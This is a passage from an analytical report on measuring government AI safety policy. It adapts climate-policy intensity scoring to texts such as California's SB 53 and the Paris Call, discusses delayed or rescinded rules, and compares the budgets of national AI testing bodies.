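| Monitoring | Half a point if the responsible agency monitors the policy, one point if a separate body does |

These six were chosen because opponents can weaken a policy at every stage, and a policy that still emerges with an ambitious target and a wide scope must have had committed backers.

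A policy's score is the average of its scores on the parts that apply to it, and a country's total for a year is the sum of the scores of the policies in force that year. A policy with scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.75 and 0.5 gets 2.75 ÷ 6, or 0.46, where a plain count would give it 1. When a government abolishes the policy, the total falls by 0.46.

The researchers scored 175 energy-production policies in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2010 on an index. The UK had more policies than Germany, but the two countries' index scores were about equal from 2002 because the average German policy scored higher, which the researchers attribute to Germany's emphasis on implementation and monitoring. A measure based on targets alone made all three countries look alike, although outside experts rated them differently.

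The index also correlated most strongly with yearly cuts in emissions, at 0.34 compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for the simpler measures, but this is weak evidence because three countries over 13 years provide at most 39 data points. The comparison with experts, which the team presents as support, is also weaker than it sounds. Austria's emissions-trading plan for 2008 to 2012 scored 0.63 throughout, but the experts rated it very good in 2008 and poor in 2009. Each researcher coded one country and then settled disagreements by discussion with the other two, so there is no figure for how often they disagreed.

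The index's weighting is a bigger problem for spotting symbolic policy. Penalties earn a quarter point in one part out of six, so they add only 0.04 to a policy's score. Germany's voluntary agreement with industry in 2000 earned 0.66 for its objectives. Edelman's theory also undercuts the political reasoning behind the index. A law with sweeping goals may pass easily if the companies it covers expect no enforcement, and its ambition would then reflect weak opposition rather than strong commitment.

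### Scoring SB 53 and the Paris Call

Two texts on advanced AI show how the six parts work outside climate policy. The first is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

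The second is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to build ways of shutting models down, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments that signed it promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and names nobody to check whether signatories keep their promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it sets no shared risk limits, that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

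The list of signatories to the Paris Call depends on the copy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies and invites new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it omits Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy doesn't. A tracker could have one entry for the Call or nine, under two titles.

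The table gives each text a strict score and a generous one, using the climate rules as far as they fit.

| Part | SB 53 | Paris Call | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 0–0.5 | 0 | SB 53 sets no limit on risk but makes companies describe their own thresholds |
| Scope | 0.25–0.75 | 0.25–0.5 | The score depends on whether the yardstick is all AI or only the most capable models |
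| Integration | 0.5 | 0.5–1 | The Call builds on five earlier initiatives and could count as a framework |
| Budget | 0 | 0, or left out | The climate team did not score framework policies on budget |
| Implementation | 0.5–1 | 0–0.25 | In California one office takes the reports and another enforces the law |
| Monitoring | 0.5–1 | 0–0.5 | The Call promises published test results but no check on signatories |
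| Average | 0.29–0.63 | 0.13–0.45 | |

A reader who applies the same standard to both texts will rank SB 53 above the Call. But the ranges of possible scores overlap, so if a strict reader scores SB 53 and a generous reader scores the Call, a voluntary declaration could rank above a statute with fines. Two teams coding different countries could easily make that mistake without noticing.

Some of the overlap comes from the scoring rules. The Call earns points for mentioning its predecessors, which requires no resources. It has no budget, so its average rises if a coder treats it as a framework policy and leaves the budget out. Objectives are the hardest part to transfer from climate policy to AI safety, because climate policy has a benchmark for 2050 and AI safety has nothing comparable.

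A better method is to separate what each text promises from the means it provides. Both texts have to be counted as having a budget of zero, since a lack of funding is part of what makes a policy symbolic.

| | SB 53 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Promises: objectives, scope and integration | 0.25–0.58 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Means: budget, implementation and monitoring | 0.33–0.67 | 0–0.25 |

The two texts promise about the same amount, but SB 53 has more means of keeping its promises, even on the strictest reading. The gap between promises and means fits Edelman's idea better than a single average does.

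SB 53's means are still modest. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, while most breaches of the EU's AI Act can cost a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Yet both laws would get the same quarter point for penalties. SB 53 also gives California no power to stop a release. Its framework duty mostly made a voluntary practice mandatory, though companies can no longer drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

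### Rules that stay in the total after losing force

A policy can also lose its force after it enters a tracker. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy from American companies. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Stanford HAI's total for 2025 still includes this export-control rule.

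Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature moved the date to the end of June 2026, and in 2026 it cut the law back. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

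| Rule | Documents it can add to a running total | What happened to the duties |
|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule | 1, or 2 if a tracker counts a rescission notice | The government withdrew most of them before they began |
| Colorado's AI Act | 3: the act, the delay and the cutback | The legislature delayed and then reduced them |
| EU high-risk duties | 2: the AI Act and the amendment | Lawmakers postponed them by 12 to 16 months |

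Together, these three rules could add six or seven documents to a count, and half of those exist because lawmakers or officials weakened something.

Some of these cases are more symbolic than others. A postponed law has some force before it starts because companies spend money preparing for it, although a second delay would encourage them to wait. Other parts of the EU's AI Act already apply, including its bans on certain uses and its duties for developers of general-purpose models. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI "nudification" apps, so it would be wrong to code it as only strengthening or only weakening regulation.

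The clean air method handles this better than a list of documents does. Knill and colleagues treat the period in which a rule applies as part of its scope, so postponing a rule would narrow that scope and lower the total. An AI tracker could get the same result by storing a start date and, where there is one, an end date for each main duty. Anyone could then count the duties in force on a chosen day. A count for 1 December 2026, for example, would leave out the diffusion rule and the EU's high-risk duties.

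### Do more laws mean larger effects?

Climate policy is the best place to test whether counts predict effects, because countries measure emissions in the same unit every year, but the results are mixed.

Knill and colleagues compared the intensity of clean air rules with emissions of three pollutants per unit of national income, allowing for factors such as economic growth and the size of industry. In their first models, each additional point of intensity went with emissions 0.55 per cent lower for sulphur dioxide, 0.30 per cent lower for nitrogen oxides and 0.12 per cent lower for carbon dioxide. These links did not hold consistently. The published article, *Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2012), concludes that changes in clean air rules cannot be "unconditionally associated" with changes in emissions.

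A later study, Eskander and Fankhauser's *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (2020), used a plain count of laws and found a clearer link. It covered 133 countries from 1999 to 2016, comparing each country with itself over time and removing trends that all countries shared. Each new climate law was associated with a 0.78 per cent fall in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of national income in its first three years, and a 1.79 per cent fall after that. If those effects simply compounded, a country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about 16 per cent less per unit of income than it would without them.

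That result is the best evidence that counting laws can be informative, but it has limits. The comparison controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, but not for a change in political will that produces new laws and lower emissions at the same time, so some of the estimated effect could come from that change. The estimate is also an average, so ten laws that each cut emissions by 1.8 per cent would look the same as one law that cut them by 16 per cent and nine that did nothing. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law, so a count seems to predict effects best when the documents have legal force and someone enforces them.

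In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) first used a statistical method to search for large, sudden drops in emissions in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They then looked for policies that had started around the same time. From a database of about 1,500 policies, they identified 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

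Dividing 63 by 1,500 would understate the success rate, because an intervention often combined several policies. If each one involved three on average, about 190 policies, or 13 per cent, contributed to a large cut. The method also misses policies that work gradually, and a cut that follows a policy may have another cause. Still, most policies were not followed by a large cut. Bans and subsidies worked much better alongside taxes or other price incentives than alone. A total can't show this because it counts policies as if they worked separately.

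The two newer studies are compatible because climate laws can reduce emissions on average even if a minority of them produce most of the large cuts. In that case, a difference of 20 laws between two countries is weak evidence of which has the better policy. The effects of laws also vary with how they are administered. Steinebach (2020) designed a study of air pollution in 14 countries around this idea, adding measures of how well governments equip and coordinate the agencies that carry out environmental rules.

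None of these estimates applies to AI. Carbon dioxide can be measured in tonnes anywhere, but AI safety has no agreed unit. The severe harms that advanced-AI safety policy aims to prevent have mostly not happened, so the absence of catastrophes doesn't show whether a law works. Most AI laws are also too recent to have had the longer-term effects that Eskander and Fankhauser found.

Counts of reported incidents are an unreliable measure of a law's effect because the law itself changes what gets reported. If developers publicly disclosed 5 serious incidents in the year before SB 53 and reported 40 to California in the year after, the law may still be working well. Countries without such a law also make a poor comparison group, because a developer that changes its testing in response to a California law will usually change it for every customer, including those in the countries without one.

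Researchers can measure some intermediate steps, such as how many developers publish a framework, how quickly they report incidents and how often outside evaluators test a model before release. These measures would show whether companies comply, but whether compliance makes the models safer is a technical question that can't be settled with policy data.

### Scoring AI policies by force

The Global Index on Responsible AI, a project of the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, separates policy on paper from policy in practice. Its first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries and territories. For each of 19 subjects, local researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions, and work by others such as universities and campaign groups. Separating frameworks from actions helps detect symbolic policy, because a country with many frameworks and few actions stands out. A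 single national score hides that difference, and a government's score can also rise because of work its universities do. The index covers responsible AI in general, including human rights, so it can't be used to rank countries on advanced-AI safety.

The forum study is more directly about force. It scored 21 instruments on 29 risks and reserved its top score of 3 for enforced provisions. The average was 0.64, between not mentioning a risk and merely acknowledging it. One person did all the scoring, so there is no estimate of how often a second reader would disagree, but the excerpts and reasons behind the scores are public for anyone to check.

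The average is low partly because it is taken over all 29 risks. A law that deals fully with one risk and has strong penalties would score 3 ÷ 29, or 0.10, while a declaration that acknowledged every risk but acted on none would score 1. The average therefore favours broad texts, as do the sector scores of Hung and colleagues.

Averages can also mislead within a single subject. On the alignment and control of AI systems, Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3 and the EU's AI Act scored 1.3. No voluntary framework scored a 3 on any risk, but a company can get many 2s by writing detailed provisions that it is free to change. The comparison is useful for finding subjects on which companies have written more than lawmakers, but it does not show that a company's policy has more force than the Act.

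Different ways of measuring regulation also capture different things. *Regulation and its metrics* (2025) applies three frameworks to the EU's rules on credit rating agencies and recommends choosing among them according to the question. For AI policy, a practical alternative to a single score is to record who must do what, from which date, who checks, and what happens to those who don't comply. Two coders are more likely to agree on whether a text contains a penalty than on whether its implementation deserves a score of 0.5 or 0.75. With these facts in separate columns, a reader could remove every policy that has no start date or nobody to enforce it, and see how much of a country's safety total remains.

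## Does following the money give a better answer?

Budgets show whether anyone is paid to carry out a policy, which a count of documents can't. Because money is scarce, they also show how a government ranks its aims, and political scientists have long used budget shares for that reason. Large programmes count for more than small ones when measured by money, so the analyst doesn't have to score each policy's importance. But the result still depends on which money the analyst follows, and on whether that money has been announced, approved or spent.

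### Six lines in a Canadian press release

In April 2024 Justin Trudeau announced a package of AI measures for that year's Canadian budget. The Prime Minister's release lists six measures totalling C$2.4 billion.

| Measure | C$ million | Share of the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and start-ups | 2,000 | 83.2% | Promotion |
| Start-ups and AI adoption, through regional agencies | 200 | 8.3% | Promotion |
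| Help for smaller firms to build and use AI | 100 | 4.2% | Promotion |
| Retraining for workers whom AI may displace | 50 | 2.1% | Neither, or safety on a broad reading |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2.1% | Safety |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 | 0.2% | Safety |
| Total | 2,405.1 | | |

Two of the six measures are safety measures, so a tracker that counted each measure once would put safety at 33 per cent. Those two measures receive C$55.1 million of the C$2,405.1 million total, or 2.3 per cent.

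The money share also changes less when the labels change. An analyst interested only in advanced AI might keep the institute and drop the commissioner's office, while one with a broad idea of harm might also count the retraining. Across these choices, safety's share ranges from 17 to 50 per cent by count but only from 2.1 to 4.4 per cent by money. The money share is this stable only if the budget lines that are hard to classify are small. If a tenth of the computing money went to researchers working on AI safety, safety's share of the package would rise to 10.6 per cent. The release does not break down the computing money, so readers cannot check how much goes to them.

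Measuring money also has the advantage that splitting a programme doesn't change the total. The scheme for smaller firms belongs to a National Research Council programme that had already supported 3,837 AI projects at 1,111 firms since 2017. If a tracker listed projects instead of programmes, a scheme like that would add thousands of promotion entries and cut safety's share of the count almost to zero, but its funding would still be C$100 million.

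The package changed after the announcement. When the government opened the safety institute in November 2024, it spread the C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. The commissioner's office was supposed to enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Canada's November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million for public AI computing, but C$800 million of that came from money the government had already set aside. Adding this figure to the 2024 announcement would probably count the C$800 million twice.

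None of these figures shows actual spending. Canada reports that later in its yearly Public Accounts, which are organised by department, so matching payments to the six lines of a press release takes some investigation.

A summary can also leave out safety spending. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) describes the whole Canadian package as "a $2.4 billion AI infrastructure package", although 17 per cent of it was for other things, including safety. The figure is in Canadian dollars, worth about US$1.75 billion at the time, but it appears in a list with US-dollar amounts for other countries. The list also shows France committing $117 billion, most of which private and foreign investors had pledged. Ranking governments by this list would therefore mean comparing a Canadian budget measure with mostly non-government investment plans.

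### What the testing bodies get

Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that works on the safety of advanced AI. These bodies' budgets are the most direct evidence of how much governments spend on this work.

Britain has the clearest figures. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. This is a 9 per cent cut before inflation, while the ministry's total research budget is due to grow faster than prices. According to a footnote, the money is meant to maintain the institute's current operations. DSIT warns that actual spending may differ from these figures, because it plans to move money away from programmes that underspend.

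UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, will put £1.6 billion directly into AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute's £240 million is 15 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, since some UKRI grants may pay for safety research and UKRI funds other AI work from its general budget.

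British funding promises for computing show why the date of a figure matters. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and for AI computing. In June 2025 it gave the Edinburgh machine £750 million. A list of announcements would include both promises but might omit the cancellation.

The U.S. Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed again and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is usually said to get $10 million a year, but that figure was originally a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes the text that accompanied the law for fiscal year 2026. That text sets aside "no less than" $55 million for the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency,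 and "up to" $10 million for the centre. Later accounts treated the $10 million as a fixed amount. By April a letter from U.S. House members (2026) described it as "allocated", and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it as the yearly allocation.

Even an appropriation isn't spending. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, list a further step in which the executive branch reviews the agency's spending plan. Several other figures for the centre come from earlier in the process:

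- In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits Congress to provide money later but doesn't provide any.
- The president's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the centre's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).
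- The Senate's summary of its own 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and lists no amount for the centre.

The $27 million therefore remains a proposal. Congress often doesn't adopt presidents' budget requests. This one would also cut the National Science Foundation's (NSF) budget from $8.8 billion to $4 billion, while the Senate bill would keep it at $8.8 billion.

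A budget request is still good evidence of what an administration wants, because the administration has to choose what to fund. Within the same NIST programme, the 2027 request adds $17 million for AI, cuts quantum technology by $28 million and cuts biotechnology by $19 million. A tracker of AI documents can't show that the request favoured AI over the other two fields.

The purpose of the new money is harder to classify. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would pay for published evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". The administration justifies the whole increase as a way to speed up innovation and spread American AI abroad. An analyst could therefore classify most of the increase as safety spending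 based on the activities it would fund, or all of it as promotion based on its stated purpose.

The EU AI Office supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models under the AI Act. It sits inside the European Commission's digital department, so its costs are mixed with that department's. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but the office has units for robotics and AI innovation as well as for safety and compliance, so that figure overstates the number of safety staff.

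| Body | Budget | Staff | The same government's AI research or computing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m planned for 2025/26, then £60m a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £1.6bn from UKRI, planned for 2026 to 2030 |
| US testing centre | Up to $10m appropriated for 2026; $27m requested for 2027 | 34 new AI posts requested for 2027 | $2.8bn requested for AI research in 2026 |
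| EU AI Office | Part of a larger department | More than 125 in 2025, on promotion as well as safety | €20bn fund for AI computing centres, announced in February 2025 |

The last column gives a different kind of figure in each row. The European fund was a target that depended partly on private investors, and the American figure is a request. The request comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which covers AI research at agencies from NASA to the agriculture department. On these figures, the American centre gets at most 0.4 per cent of what the administration requested for AI research, compared with 15 per cent in Britain. This gap is partly because the American total includes many more kinds of research than the British one.

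The direct comparison between the two testing bodies is stronger. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's, so Britain spends roughly 60 times as much on its testing body relative to national income. Correcting for definitions or exchange rates could not plausibly close a gap that large.

Other American programmes also make the testing centre look small. The National Science Foundation's $100 million programme for regional AI research infrastructure will start with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). An even split would give each hub $10 million, as much as Congress allowed the centre for a year, though a hub's money may have to last longer. In July the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded research (Kovac,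 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge came as the White House's science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

### How Stanford adds up public spending

The broadest published estimate of government spending on AI comes from Stanford HAI, whose 2026 report puts American public investment at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Grants make up $15.9 billion of that, contracts $3.9 billion, and "other transaction agreements" about $650 million. The Pentagon often uses these agreements, which fall outside the usual purchasing rules, for prototypes.

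For contracts that began without any AI, the team counts only the money that an agency commits after AI first appears in the contract, and adjusts for money that agencies later take back. If an agency pays a software company $10 million a year from 2015 and adds an AI tool in 2021, counting the whole contract through 2024 would give $100 million, while Stanford's rule gives $40 million. If the AI tool costs only $2 million a year, the true figure is $8 million. The rule removes most of the error in this example, but its total is still five times the true figure.

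The European total of $3.7 billion over the same period covers only contracts, because European countries don't publish grants in a consistent form. Many of these contracts are framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for later purchases, and official notices usually report the maximum. If a health service signs a framework worth up to £100 million and buys £12 million of software through it, the data will show £100 million.

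Stanford HAI presents the American and European totals separately for these reasons. The American total is more than five times the European one, but only the American total includes grants. Without them, it is about $4.6 billion, only a quarter more than Europe's, and the European figure is probably too high because of the ceilings. The gap in total spending will remain unknown until someone collects data on European grants.

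In Europe, the gap between countries can depend on whether one compares the number of contracts or their value. Britain signed 738 AI contracts, about a fifth more than Germany's 611, but Britain's were worth more than three times as much. Some of the gap in value may come from large British framework agreements that agencies never fully used.

None of these figures separates safety from promotion. In 2024 the defence department provided 74 per cent of the American money in contracts and other transaction agreements. The health department and the NSF each provided about 40 per cent of the grant money. The total includes grants for finding tumours with AI under the same label as grants for studying whether an AI system can deceive its testers.

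### Do American research budgets have a safety column?

The federal government's yearly account of its AI research budget comes close to reporting spending by goal. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, says the account is aligned with the strategies in the government's 2019 plan for AI research. One of the plan's eight strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

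The published table divides the money among 12 programme areas, such as AI, robotics, cybersecurity and the management of large datasets, and has no column for any of those strategies. In 2023, agencies spent $3.12 billion on AI research, of which $1.91 billion was in the AI area. Counting only that area would miss the other 39 per cent, which was in programmes mainly about something else.

The $84 million of AI research in the cybersecurity area in 2023 is a poor measure of safety funding. According to the notes, research on how attackers could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals, which is close to advanced-AI safety, belongs to the AI area, along with machine vision and new kinds of chip. The cybersecurity area covers cybersecurity research in general, much of which may use AI to defend networks rather than to make AI itself safer.

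The account has other limits. NITRD calls the series "nondefense", but the notes to its chart of agencies list several defence offices, so it isn't clear how much military research the series includes. The table also mixes actual spending for 2023, the enacted budget for 2024 and a request of $3.32 billion for 2025. The later supplement gives a request of $2.8 billion for 2026, about 16 per cent less than the 2025 request. It lists AI security and resilience as a subject of federal AI research but, like the earlier table, reports the money by agency and programme area.

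A researcher could build the missing column from individual grants. Stanford's data include 22,364 American AI grants since 2013, and a person or a language model could read each one's public description. Safety is probably as rare among grants as among documents, so human checkers would still have to read many of them. One large safety grant could also greatly change the estimated share of money, so their sample should include all of the largest grants.

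### What a budget leaves out

The strongest reason not to rely on budgets is that regulation puts most of its costs on companies. The Canadian commissioner's office had the smallest of the six budget lines, C$5.1 million, but it was supposed to enforce duties on private companies across the country. If the act had passed, the office might have mattered more for safety than the institute, which had ten times the money.

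American figures show how much safety spending government budgets could miss. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025, 14 times what the federal government invested in 12 years. A law that made companies spend the equivalent of 0.1 per cent of that on outside safety tests would cost them about $286 million a year. That is nearly 29 times the maximum funding for the government's testing centre, yet the law might cost the government only a few inspectors' salaries. A ranking by government safety spending would put a government that passed such a law far below one that funded a modest institute.

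This objection also applies to policies that promote AI. A tax break for data centres costs the government revenue but doesn't appear as spending on AI. Faster permits, leases of public land and the repeal of a rule can all help AI companies while costing the government little or nothing. Correcting for policies that cost little therefore doesn't necessarily raise safety's share.

Prices also differ, since computing power is expensive and evaluating a model mostly requires skilled people and much less hardware. In the Canadian package, leaving out the C$2 billion for computing raises safety's share from 2.3 to 13.6 per cent. Neither percentage is the right one. A government equally serious about both aims would still spend much more on computing, just as a city spends more on roads than on road-safety inspectors.

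A fairer test is how much of the job each budget covers. Suppose a competent testing team costs $50 million a year and a useful national computing programme costs $4 billion. A $10 million testing budget would then cover a fifth of the cost, and a $2 billion computing budget would cover half. Safety would be less well funded, but by a factor of 2.5 rather than 200. These full costs are invented, and analysts would disagree about the real ones. Comparing a body's budget with its own past budget avoids some of this problem, because past spending is a reasonable guide to what its work costs. The planned cut to the British institute is therefore more informative than the ratio of its budget to UKRI's spending.

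Published budgets don't show all government spending on AI. The AI Security Center, which Congress wrote into law in the 2025 defence act, is part of the US National Security Agency, whose budget is classified. Regulators that check AI in medical devices or aircraft usually pay for the work from general funds, so their budgets don't mention AI. Classified spending also covers military uses of AI, so the published figures could understate spending on safety or on promotion, and outsiders can't tell which they understate more.

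Budget figures also can't show whether a government body is doing its work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. The appropriation covered the whole fiscal year, so the budget figures did not change when the reports stopped.
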